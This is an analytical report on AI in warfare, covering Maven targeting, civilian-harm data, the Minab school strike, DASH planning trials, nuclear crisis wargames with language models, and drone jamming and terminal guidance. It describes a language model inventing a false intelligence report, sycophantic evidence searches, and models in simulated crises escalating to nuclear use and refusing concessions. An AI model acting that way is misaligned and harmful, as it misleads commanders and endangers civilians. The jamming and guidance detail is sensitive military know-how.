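A fair comparison of Maven with soldiers would give both the same footage, with the correct answers known in advance, and record how long each took and how many targets each found. Evidence from operations is much less controlled. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Barisha, Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Barakat, a survivor, told the broadcaster NPR that he and two friends were farm workers on their way home. The friends died and he lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim, as Shabibi recounts.

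If Barakat's account is true, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, and a test of recall would count that as a success. The error came in deciding what the vehicle was doing there, and a more accurate vehicle detector would not have prevented it.

Manson's book *Project Maven* gives much worse figures for the first generation of models. Their detection accuracy was below 30%, and at times below 10%, in unfamiliar terrain and uncertain conditions, according to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026). These models are years old, so the figures don't show how accurate Maven is now. The Pentagon took models to war zones, including Somalia, despite such weaknesses.

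Shabibi's Airwars study of November 2026 looked for Maven's effects in Somalia by comparing US strikes in the two years before the system arrived at Baledogle Airbase in December 2017 with those in the two years after. The deaths per strike below are calculated from the study's counts, as reported in Bot Mutiny.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
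| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

The larger number of strikes accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, since 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians at the earlier rate of deaths per strike. The higher toll per strike accounts for the other 19.

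Maven's goals included finding more targets and speeding up strikes, so the increase is consistent with the system working as intended. However, policy changes made at almost the same time could have produced all of it without any AI. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Strikes there had previously required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed, and the administration loosened those rules. It also let lower-ranking commanders approve strikes and made more use of private contractors.

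The death counts are uncertain too. The Intercept (2020) reported that US Africa Command maintained its strikes and raids in Somalia had caused only two civilian casualties in more than a decade, a woman and a child in April 2018. Airwars works from local reports and public records, and much of its pre-2019 data came from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism. Its archived page *US Forces in Somalia* gives a minimum of 91 civilian deaths for the whole campaign since 2007, fewer than the 104 in the study's four years alone. The study probably includes alleged strikes that the archived total left out, since that total covers only declared or likely US actions. This discrepancy doesn't disprove the increase, but the size of the increase may depend on which strikes Airwars counts.

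Shabibi finds no evidence that Maven reduced civilian harm, which is a fair reading of the counts. The counts can't establish that Maven caused the extra deaths either. To separate Maven's effect from that of the new rules, a researcher would need to know which strikes used it, and that information remains classified.

The military may not always know whether Maven helped choose a target. In February 2024, a strike in al-Qaim, Iraq, killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, on a night when US aircraft carried out 85 strikes. According to Press.lv's *Проект Maven*, an official later said that Maven's algorithms had helped choose targets, but the military could not say whether they had played a part in the strike that killed him. Without records of which strikes used the algorithms, nobody can calculate Maven's precision in combat.

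AI could plausibly reduce harm. Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, argued in 2021 that AI could eventually identify targets better than people do. He cited an analysis that attributed roughly half of the US-caused civilian casualties it examined in Afghanistan to mistaken identity, according to The Western Journal's *More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons*. Better detectors could prevent some of these mistakes, but they could also lead to more strikes. Total deaths would rise if strikes increased faster than the error rate fell.

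### Decoys and unfamiliar terrain

Detectors often fail under distribution shift, when new images differ from the training data. A model trained on images of trucks in the desert may rely on the trucks' shadows or their contrast with the sand, and snow removes some of those cues. GZERO Media's *Inside the Pentagon's AI war machine* reports that algorithms trained in one environment fail in another.

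A detector's confidence score gives little protection against false detections. A score of 0.9 means that an object strongly resembles what the model was trained to label as a launcher. It can be read as a 90% chance of being right only if somebody has checked the model's scores against results in similar conditions. In new terrain, a detector can give high scores to false targets, and a commander who raises the threshold may lose the real targets first.

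Decoys exploit the same weakness. Armies have long used decoys such as inflatable tanks, and a good one resembles the images that the detector learned from. Suppose the enemy adds 200 decoys to the 100 launchers in the earlier example, and each decoy fools both sensors as often as a real launcher would. The pair would then flag 162 decoys as well as 81 launchers and about 10 ordinary vehicles. Precision would fall from 89% to 32%, even though both sensors could still tell launchers from ordinary vehicles as well as before.

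Language models may help identify decoys, because a decoy needs no fuel or crew. An analyst could use a model to check whether reports mention deliveries or radio traffic at the site. The enemy can fake those too, but keeping the fakes consistent with each other is harder than setting up an inflatable launcher.

### Invented facts and one-sided searches

Language models are prone to a different failure, making false statements in fluent prose. They learn to generate likely text, which is not always true. If the archive doesn't answer a question, the model may still write a plausible answer. Grossman and Goldman add that training takes months, so many models are out of date and make simple errors about ongoing events.

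A false report nearly led to a confrontation with China in spring 2026. During the Iran war, the US military circulated an intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme, and forces began planning a response. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* that AI had helped produce the report. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Data Is the Target* says that US forces came close to boarding the ship and that the AI system had access to both intercepted signals and public data.

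Justin Lynch, a defence specialist at the Special Competitive Studies Project, a US think tank, saw the error as a reason to favour narrow tools. In a Daily Caller News Foundation interview carried by The Western Journal, he said that, judging by public reports, an analyst seemed to have used a chatbot that wasn't designed for targeting. A specialized targeting tool might well have avoided this error, since a vehicle detector cannot invent a claim about nuclear cargo. But it also couldn't have identified what was inside the ship, so an analyst trying to find out would still have needed to combine scattered reports, with or without a chatbot.

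People can also catch a sensor model's errors more easily than a language model's. An analyst can look at a box on an image and often see within seconds that the model has mislabeled a fuel truck. A written assessment is harder to check because it may combine dozens of sources, some of which the reader isn't cleared to see. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) uses the ship incident to argue that keeping a person in charge of the final decision is not enough.

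A language model can also mislead without inventing anything, by finding material that seems to support a mistaken suspicion. *هشدار سنتکام نشان میدهد خطر هوش مصنوعی، ساخت مدارک سفارشی*, an article by Young Journalists Club, an Iranian outlet hostile to the US military, reports an example from Andrew Moore, whom CENTCOM hired in 2023 as its first adviser on AI. An officer suspects a house because a black pickup is parked nearby, and asks an AI system for evidence. Within seconds the system returns 15,000 items that seem to support the suspicion, though it may still be the wrong house.

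Evidence supports a suspicion only to the extent that it is more likely to turn up if the suspicion is true than if it is false. Suppose that one house in 100 is a military site, and that a certain kind of report exists for 90% of military sites and 60% of ordinary houses. One such report multiplies the odds by 1.5, which raises the probability from 1% to about 1.5%. Ten independent reports would raise it to 37%, but if all ten repeat one rumour, it stays at about 1.5%. If the system searches so hard that it would find supporting evidence for any house, finding some leaves the probability at 1%.

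This is the same problem as correlated sensors, but it is harder to detect. An engineer can test whether a camera and a radar make the same mistakes, but the common origin of 15,000 items may be several copies back, and an analyst reading one item a minute would need 250 hours to read them all. GZERO Media quotes Manson as saying that the US military knows about sycophancy, the tendency of models to go along with their users, but does not yet have sufficient fixes.

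The officer can take some simple precautions, such as also asking for evidence against the suspicion, having the system group items by their original source, and running the same search on a few ordinary houses nearby. If those houses also produce thousands of supporting items, the first 15,000 were very weak evidence. Moore wants people to examine the chain of evidence before they decide. He has said that AI's speed should give them more time for judgement, but they lose that time if commanders use the speed to process five times as many targets.

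## Command and control across many sensors and weapons

Information about a confirmed target is of little use until it reaches someone who can strike it. A satellite may spot a missile launcher that an Air Force radar is tracking, while the only weapon within range is on a Navy ship. Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2) is the US effort to connect sensors, commanders and weapons across services and allies. In *Air Force, Space Force Advance AI Battle Management Integration in MASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026), Col. John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the Air Force's contribution, says the CJADC2 campaign plan "demands that we make better, timelier decisions".

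### Five jobs for a connected force

CJADC2 has to put data into common formats, merge sensor reports into single tracks, pair weapons with targets, keep friendly forces out of each other's way (deconfliction) and turn all of this into plans. Conventional software can do much of each job.

| Job | Ordinary software or optimization | Narrow models | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common data formats | Converts messages, units and map coordinates | Little role | Pull facts out of free text |
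| Track fusion | Combines positions and predicts movement | Identify objects in each sensor's data | Link a track to written reports |
| Pairing weapons with targets | Searches for the best assignment | Estimate the chance of a hit | Turn spoken or written limits into settings |
| Deconfliction | Checks paths and times for clashes | Predict where other aircraft will go | Read airspace restrictions written as prose |
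| Planning | Schedules aircraft, fuel and timing | Predict results in simulations | Draft options and orders |

A shared data format saves a great deal of programming. To connect 20 systems directly, programmers would have to write translators for 190 pairs. If every system converts its data to and from the shared format, they need to write only 20 translators. Getting 20 organisations to agree on the format and keep to it is harder than writing the translators.

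Track fusion is mostly statistics. If two sensors report the same vehicle with independent position errors of σ₁ and σ₂, the best combined estimate has an error of

σ = 1 / √(1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

If two reports have errors of 100 m and 50 m, their combined error is about 45 m. Before averaging them, the software has to check that both concern the same vehicle. Reports 150 m apart easily could, but reports a kilometre apart almost certainly don't, unless the vehicle moved between them. In a tight column of trucks, position alone isn't enough to tell which vehicle each report concerns, and an image model that compares the vehicles' appearance can help.

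Deconfliction suits computers even better. A program compares the path and timing of every flight with those of every other flight. For 100 flights, that means 4,950 pairs, which a laptop can check in well under a second.

Language models add the most in planning, because a plan has to explain the operation's purpose and what each unit should do if things go wrong. In an account from the Modern War Institute at West Point, a brigade's staff talked through a defensive operation for 20 minutes. Thirty minutes later, an AI tool had turned the transcript into a first draft of the order. But the officers were already in the twelfth hour of their planning cycle and had worked out the operation themselves, so the tool mainly saved them writing time.

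### Pairing weapons with targets

Mathematicians call the pairing job the weapon-target assignment problem. Let Vⱼ be the value of target j and pᵢⱼ the chance that weapon i destroys it. Let xᵢⱼ be 1 if weapon i goes to target j and 0 if it doesn't. The aim is to minimise the value that survives,

Σⱼ Vⱼ Πᵢ (1 − pᵢⱼ)^xᵢⱼ

without sending any weapon to more than one target. The product covers cases where several weapons attack the same target. Two weapons with a 50% chance each leave a 25% chance that it survives.

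Here is a small example with three weapons and three targets. The table gives each weapon's chance of destroying each target.

| | Launcher (value 10) | Radar (value 8) | Depot (value 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Weapon B | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Weapon C | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

A planner who starts with the best single shot sends A to the launcher, destroying 9 points of value on average. B then does best against the radar (2.4) and C against the depot (1.8), for a total of 13.2. Swapping A and B raises the total to 16.2, because B is nearly as good as A against the launcher but much worse against the radar.

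A computer can check all 27 ways of assigning three weapons to three targets. With 20 weapons and 20 targets there are about 10²⁶ ways, too many to check one by one, and no known method solves every large case quickly. Optimization programs that need neither machine learning nor a general model still find good answers in practice, partly because most weapons are out of range of most targets.

Bad inputs can eliminate the gain. If B is infrared-guided and cloud cuts its chance to 0.1 against everything, the 16.2-point plan is worth only 9.2, less than the first plan's 11.6. An algorithm made a similar mistake in a 2025 Air Force trial when it proposed infrared-guided weapons in the wrong weather, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*. The values also need human judgement. Destroying a radar that protects the enemy's nuclear forces could set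 off a nuclear crisis, but the formula doesn't include that risk unless someone lowers the radar's value or forbids the strike.

### The slowest stage sets the pace

A targeting process can't run faster than its slowest stage. Say that detectors find 500 possible targets an hour, analysts can review 60 and staff can assign weapons to 100. If every target passes review, the number that comes out each hour is

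output = min(500, 60, 100) = 60

Doubling detection to 1,000 targets an hour leaves output at 60 and only makes the review queue grow faster, by 940 targets an hour instead of 440. Doubling review to 120 raises output to 100, where weapon assignment becomes the limit.

After ten hours at 500 detections an hour, 4,400 targets are waiting, and the last would wait about three days. A mobile launcher would have moved by then. Software that moves the most urgent targets to the front of the queue could therefore be more useful than a better detector.

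Under a limit that allowed only narrow models, a force could still use them to speed up detection and use ordinary optimization to speed up weapon assignment. A general model could add more to review, because review is mostly reading and checking, but only if checking the model's answers takes less time than the model saves. A force that gave up general models might lose little on four of the five jobs and still fall behind if its rival's analysts could review twice as many targets equally well.

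A commander can also speed up review without new technology by having analysts spend less time on each target. Ten analysts who each take ten minutes per target review 60 targets an hour. They could keep up with 500 detections an hour by taking 72 seconds per target.

### The Maven Smart System in the Iran war

The Maven Smart System combines most of these jobs on one screen. The Tom's Hardware article *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* describes it based on Palantir's public demonstrations. The system takes in data from more than 150 sources, including satellites, drones, radar and intercepted signals. Image models draw yellow boxes around possible targets, while blue outlines mark friendly forces and no-strike zones. The AI Asset Tasking Recommender then suggests a munition and an aircraft or other platform for each target.

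Staff plan a strike by clicking, dragging and dropping, which reduces hours or days of work to minutes, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. Some of that saving probably has little to do with AI. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, as saying that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" separate systems. People who no longer copy coordinates between programs save time whether or not a model is involved.

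Vice Adm. Frank Whitworth, who headed the agency that then oversaw Maven, said in March 2026 that the platform could generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. Using it, about 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps reportedly matched the targeting output of a 2,000-person cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Sensors, networks and ordinary software also improved in the two decades after the invasion, so AI can't account for the whole hundredfold difference.

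Maven's biggest test was Operation Epic Fury, the US air and missile campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Officials credit Maven with the 2,000 targets of the first 96 hours (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). In September, Stanley said Maven had helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). These figures average about 21 and 14 targets an hour, respectively.

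The pace of strikes seems to have been steady after the first day. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or over 40 an hour. According to official totals, they struck about 14 an hour for the next three days and between 13 and 14 an hour for the remaining 34 days. Target lists from before the war may explain the fast start. After that, the supply of recommendations probably did not limit the pace, since at Whitworth's rate Maven could have produced 13,000 in 13 hours. Review, limited aircraft or munitions, or a shortage of worthwhile targets could each have done so.

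Reports conflict on what the language models did. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites earlier reports that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. The difference could be partly in wording, if Claude proposed places for analysts to examine and some people counted those as targets. Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) credits Maven as a whole, citing senior officials who said it helped them pick top-priority targets and the weapons to use against those targets.

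Like the figures for the first 96 hours, the 38-day total comes without a comparison, so it doesn't show what Maven or its language models contributed. US forces also used other AI tools at the same time, including one that Lt. Gen. Conley of Air Force Special Operations Command said had "saved a lot of aircraft" (Seck, 2026, *AI tool has 'saved a lot of aircraft' in Epic Fury*). Records of how long each target spent at each stage, with and without the language model, would be much better evidence. A count of targets also doesn't show how much each strike hurt Iran's ability to fight, or whether the target was the right one.

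### The Minab school strike

On the first day of the war, US missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 teachers. A United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

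The school stood fewer than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and had once been inside the compound. A wall went up to separate them some time between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images cited by Air Force Times. US databases still listed the site as military. An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*.

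Most of what the public knows about the Pentagon's inquiry comes from unnamed officials who spoke to Bloomberg. They blamed faulty intelligence, old imagery and heavy reliance on AI. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that, according to these officials, some US Central Command staff expected Maven to flag dated or inconsistent intelligence. They also mentioned cuts in civilian-protection staff and an order for an overwhelming opening assault, which left less time to finish the target list. Palantir said it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence, and Bloomberg found no evidence that Palantir's software was at fault. Palantir later built tools to look for inconsistencies in intelligence.

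Three sources gave CNN a different account, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. They said the Pentagon's target-development platform did contain warnings to recheck old intelligence, but people ignored them for "expediency". If so, some staff may have trusted software to flag problems while others dismissed its warnings. In March, Semafor's sources had already blamed humans rather than AI.

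AI's exact role in the Minab strike is still unclear. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The New Indian Express, however, finds nothing in the reporting to establish that an AI system decided to attack it. Maven may have merely displayed the site from an old target list, a model could have ranked it highly, or a language model could have summarised the outdated entry. Investigators submitted findings to Central Command in April, according to Egypt Independent, but in mid-October Pentagon officials planned to withhold the report until after the November elections.

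Based on the facts officials have described, an ordinary link between two databases might have prevented the strike. A narrow model that compares old and new satellite images might have flagged the wall and the playground. A language model could have found the analyst's note, but only if someone had connected the model to the system that held the note.

### Machine-made plans in the DASH trials

DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, is a series of US Air Force trials that began in 2025. Companies get about two weeks to build planning tools. Military staff and the tools then work on the same invented problems, such as how to strike a set of targets with the aircraft available. Both produce candidate plans, called "courses of action", and the Air Force judges whether these would work. The results below come from Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans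 faster than humans can* (2025) and, for the third trial, the Air Force's account in DVIDS's *Human-Machine Teaming in Battle Management*.

| Trial | People | Machines |
|---|---|---|
| DASH-1 | Baseline | Seven times faster, with no more mistakes |
| DASH-2 | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds, some of them unworkable |
| DASH-3 | About 19 minutes, 48% of plans valid | Up to 90% faster, 97% of the best tool's plans valid |

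In the second trial, the machines were 400 times faster, but their errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong sensor for the weather. An expert needs several minutes to find a subtle flaw, compared with the few seconds a reviewer needs to spot an obvious blunder, so checking the plans may take up much of the time saved in writing them.

The DASH-3 comparison, 97% against 48%, favours the machines in several ways. It compares the best tool with the typical performance of the people. The Air Force had also deliberately given its staff unfamiliar problems, such as protecting a drifting Navy ship, and put them under time pressure. One of the staff was an enlisted airman with two years of training and no experience of electronic warfare. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026), Ohlund explains that people and machines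 received the same 20 or so pages of background, which the people often forgot under stress. The company behind the best tool had converted all the spreadsheets and text into a form its software could read. In a war, somebody would have to repeat that work every time the data changed.

Ohlund also said none of the tools was ready for operational use. Generating options is only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model of how to produce an executable plan. If all the steps took equally long, generating options instantly would shorten the process by about 8%.

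Generating solutions faster can also overload the people who choose among them. Collins (2026), in *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management*, reports that two companies' systems produced over 6,000 solutions to 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. If 97% were valid, about 180 would still be flawed, and reading them all at one minute each would take a person 100 hours. The systems ranked their solutions, so a commander could look at only the top few, but the ranking would then largely determine the choice.

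The trials provide little evidence about how narrow systems compare with general ones. The Air Force did not identify the companies, and its warnings about invented facts suggest that some of the tools used language models. Others may have been mostly optimization programs. Since then, the Air Force has moved towards composite systems. In a 2026 trial, a government-owned "orchestrator" let competing companies' programs run side by side, according to ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*. The Air Force could use the same set-up to compare a language model with an optimizer on identical problems.

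### Language models in simulated crises

DASH's problems had fixed goals, and the enemy did not bargain. Commanders in a real crisis must also guess how the other side will respond, and researchers have used wargames to study how language models handle this. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games.

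In each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The program occasionally replaced a model's chosen action with a more aggressive one to simulate an accident, and only the side that had the accident knew about it.

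Each model controlled a side 14 times, counting both sides when it played against itself. The table shows how often each model reached each of three levels of escalation.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic nuclear strikes | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

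In both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars, a simulated accident pushed an already extreme choice to the top of the scale. Gemini chose all-out war once, deliberately. No model picked any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. The mildest action any of them took was to return to the starting position.

Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. It lost every open-ended game against a different model but won 75% with a deadline, partly because its rivals had come to expect restraint. Payne cautions that each deadline was tied to a particular scenario, so the scenario itself may have caused some of the change.

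These games are weak evidence about what the same models would advise in a real war. A single game changes a model's score by about seven percentage points, and a model playing a leader who is trying to win a game may behave differently from one drafting options for a general. Newer models may also behave differently. Still, the results fit with two earlier studies, both from 2024, that Payne summarises. Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate, and Lamparth and colleagues found that models were more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US–China crisis.

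The games suggest that a general agent planning a campaign could misjudge an opponent's resolve or judge badly when to bluff. A weapon assignment program doesn't make such judgements, because it only searches for the best answer to a problem that people have set. An army could limit the danger by letting the agent draft supply schedules and flight plans while people decide how far to escalate.

### Agents, automation bias and time to decide

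Scale AI, which sells AI planning tools to the Pentagon, has called for "agentic warfare", in which groups of agents monitor the battlefield and plan and carry out complex actions faster than any officer could. The Washington Times (2026) describes a report in which two Scale AI executives, Dan Tadross and Jared Jonker, argue that language models now mostly help "clever junior staffers" to summarise emails and draft memos. Operational plans, they say, take two years to write and are often out of date by the time they are printed. They warn that in a war with China, the United States might not have even two days. The Pentagon's Agent Network project pursues a similar idea.

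The executives' concern about slow plans is reasonable. If an enemy destroys an airfield, a staff that can rework its plan in an hour has an advantage over one that needs a week. But Scale AI's own figure is more modest. Its sponsored page *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster* advertises a 36% time saving from Thunderforge, a planning project at the US commands for the Pacific and Europe. A two-year process cut by 36% would still take more than 15 months.

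Critics worry about automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice because it has usually been right. An article in Military Strategy Magazine describes a hypothetical officer who has 30 seconds to authorise a strike that could start a world war. She trusts the system after a week of successful engagements, and she has no time to check whether this recommendation is wrong.

A more reliable machine can make this problem worse. For example, if a tool produces 500 recommendations a day, 3% of them are wrong, and reviewers catch 90% of the errors, an average of 1.5 bad recommendations get through each day. If an improved version is wrong only 1% of the time, but reviewers now trust it and catch just 30% of its errors, 3.5 get through. If the new version is also faster and the commander uses it to handle five times as many targets, the number rises to 17.5.

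Central Command adviser Andrew Moore and Capt. Dennis Williams, a Canadian participant in DASH-3, both argue that automation can give people more time to think. Commanders may not use it that way, however. In the Minab case, staff reportedly relied on software while working through a very large target list against a deadline. Commanders could test for automation bias in exercises by mixing a few deliberately flawed plans with the real ones and counting how many the reviewers catch.

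## Electronic warfare, drones and adaptation to countermeasures

Electronic warfare is the use of radio energy to find, disrupt or deceive an enemy's radios, radars and navigation. A connected force depends on radio links, which enemies attack, and these attacks affect drones most. People pilot most of the drones in Ukraine remotely, so losing the link usually means losing the drone, as Scharre observed in *Four Battlegrounds for Artificial Intelligence* after a visit there in 2024.

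### How jamming works

The pilot of a first-person-view (FPV) drone steers it by radio while watching video from its camera. A jammer transmits noise on the same frequencies, until the drone can no longer pick out the pilot's commands. Distance matters a great deal because a radio signal weakens with the square of the distance it travels. If the pilot's transmitter has power P₁ and is d₁ away from the drone, and the jammer has power P₂ and is d₂ away, the jamming is stronger than the commands by a factor of

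(P₂ / P₁) × (d₁ / d₂)²

Suppose a pilot uses a 1-watt transmitter to fly a drone at a vehicle 10 km away that carries a 10-watt jammer. When the drone is halfway there, the jamming it receives is 10 times as strong as the pilot's commands. At 250 m from the vehicle, the jamming is about 15,000 times as strong.

The pilot can use frequency hopping, in which the radio switches rapidly among, say, 100 channels in an order shared only by the pilot's equipment and the drone. A jammer that cannot follow the switching has to spread its power over all 100 channels. Halfway to the target, the jamming on each channel is then only a tenth as strong as the commands, so the commands get through. At 250 m from the target, the jamming is still about 150 times as strong as the commands. Terrain, antennas and error correction change these numbers, but hopping generally protects a drone better on the way to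 its target than near it.

Russian units use portable jammers that cover a radius of 200 to 300 m around valuable equipment, according to *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 CSIS report that Kateryna Bondar based on dozens of interviews. Larger jammers with their own generators cover much wider areas. Ukrainian jamming often disrupts Ukrainian drones too.

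### Finishing the attack without a link

With terminal guidance, software on the drone flies the last part of the attack. Grossman and Goldman describe the most common method, called pixel lock. The pilot finds and marks a target while the link still works, and the software stores the patch of the image that shows it. In each new video frame, the software scores possible patches by how likely they are to show the same object, then steers towards the best match.

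The pilot has to lock on to the target before the drone enters the jammed zone. If the drone then has 300 m to fly at 20 m per second, the software needs to hold the target for only about 15 seconds. The software also helps where there is no jamming, because the link between drone and pilot can lag. Bondar reports delays of two to three seconds, during which a truck driving at 60 km/h moves 33 to 50 m.

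For $50 to $100, the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law sells a camera and small computer that fit common FPV drones. Another system, VGI-9, can also hold a drone's height, speed and direction while it crosses a jammed area, and the pilot then takes over again. Drones with these systems usually hit a tank, though not necessarily where its armour is weakest.

All of this software is narrow AI. The military analyst Oleksii Hetman says in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* that it compares camera images with stored examples and adjusts the drone's flight, but doesn't understand the situation as an operator does. A Ukrainian programmer calls the current state "task-level autonomy" in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*. A large general model would not fit on a $50 computer and would have little to do in the last 15 seconds of flight.

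### Hit rates with and without terminal guidance

Bondar's interviewees gave these success rates for drone strikes. The last column is calculated from the middle of each range.

| Type of mission | Reported success rate | Average number of drones per success |
|---|---|---|
| Most small FPV drones, flown by hand | 10–15% | 8 |
| FPV drones flown by highly skilled pilots | 30–50% | 2.5 |
| Drones with autonomous navigation | 70–80% | 1.3 |

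Autonomous functions nearly double the success rate of even skilled pilots. They also make skill less important, because soldiers can learn to use them in less than a day.

The figures come from people in several Ukrainian military organisations and companies who agreed on them, and some of those companies sell guidance systems. The report describes no controlled trial and does not state whether the 70 to 80% includes drones that crashed or lost contact before the pilot could lock on. If a fifth of drones never reached lock-on, a 75% success rate after lock-on would mean a 60% success rate for all launches.

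Ukraine held a more formal test in September 2026. Each drone had to fly 2 km, lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 m and hit it without the pilot touching the controls. Six of seven companies passed by hitting the target at least twice in three attempts, according to Censor.NET's *Ministry of Defense and Brave1 tested AI-guided drones*.

The pass mark is not a hit rate, but it allows a rough check. A drone that hits with probability p passes with probability

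3p² − 2p³

A drone with a 76% hit rate would pass about 86% of the time, or six times in seven, which fits Bondar's range. But with only seven companies, this is weak evidence. If every drone had a true hit rate of just 50%, at least six companies would still pass in about one in 16 such tests. Censor.NET also doesn't mention any jamming during the test. The ministry says hits with AI guidance have risen tenfold since the start of 2026, but this could simply mean Ukraine is using many more guided drones.

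### A countermeasure cycle in Ukraine

In a countermeasure cycle, one side fields a capability, the other finds a way to reduce its effect, and the first adapts. The steps below overlapped, and the dates show roughly when each became important.

1. Radio control, 2022. Small drones relied on radio links when Russia began its full-scale invasion. The American company Skydio had designed its X2 drone to US military requirements from the early 2010s, with fixed frequencies, and Russian jamming cut its range and broke its connections.
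2. Jamming and frequency changes, 2022 to 2024. Drone makers added new frequencies and hopping, while jammer crews widened their coverage. Skydio staff visited Ukraine more than 30 times in these years, and the company's later X10D drone can resist jamming. By September 2026, manufacturers were showing modular FPV drones with changeable frequencies, as RBC-Ukraine reported.
3. Fibre-optic cable, 2024. Russian forces used drones that unwind a thin glass fibre behind them in the fighting in Kursk, and Ukraine soon fielded its own. A jammer cannot block signals inside the fibre. But the cable adds weight, limits range and can snag or break.
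4. Machine-vision guidance, from 2024. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones that year, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million drones it built.
5. Nets, 2025. Both armies hung nets over roads and positions. Neither a cable nor a better image tracker gets a drone through a net, which is why Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, lists netting beside jamming among the responses that limit each innovation.
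6. Interceptors, by 2026. Ukraine hunts long-range attack drones with small interceptor drones, which increasingly use automatic terminal guidance themselves.

Russia's latest response to interception is to build more drones. By September 2026, Ukraine was shooting down 55% of Russia's jet-powered drones, and Russia planned to spend $12 billion on more (Zoria, 2026, *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%*). At that rate, Russia has to launch about 2.2 drones for each one that gets through, and if it can afford to do so, it doesn't need a technical way to avoid interception.

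Russia and Ukraine are in a similar contest over satellite navigation. Russian glide bombs carry multi-element antennas, which combine the elements' signals to cancel noise from a jammer's direction. An antenna with N elements can in principle cancel up to N − 1 jammers. Russia moved from four elements to eight by March 2024 and to 12 by April 2025, and has since begun mass production of a 16-element version, according to Militarnyi's *Russian Guided Bombs Became Significantly More Accurate Despite Ukrainian Electronic Warfare Countermeasures* (2026).

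Journalists at the Ukrainian site Texty.org.ua looked for the effect in satellite images. They counted bomb craters outside open fields, presumably because troops shelter in tree lines and buildings. In one area in June 2025, they found 285 such craters, 1.3 times as many as random bombing would have produced. In another area from May to July 2026, the ratio ranged from nearly 2 to 3.5. They didn't know the real targets, and differences between the two areas may explain some of the change. Accuracy fell slightly between May and July 2026, and they thought Ukraine might be adapting its jamming.

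### Recognising unfamiliar signals

Jammer crews also have to identify the signals they want to disrupt. Traditionally, their equipment compares each signal with a library of known radars and radios. This works badly when an enemy changes a radar's signal through software or keeps a special mode unused until wartime. Cognitive electronic warfare uses machine learning to recognise such signals and choose a response.

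The receiver first turns radio waves into numbers. Software then measures features such as frequency, pulse length and the time between pulses. Engineers train a neural network on labelled recordings, and the network estimates the probability that a new signal belongs to each known type.

The network must also be able to label a signal as unknown, or it will misclassify a new type of radar as a known one. One method represents each signal as a point in a mathematical space where similar signals lie close together. A signal far from every known group probably comes from unfamiliar equipment, and several such signals that lie close together may come from the same new type of radar.

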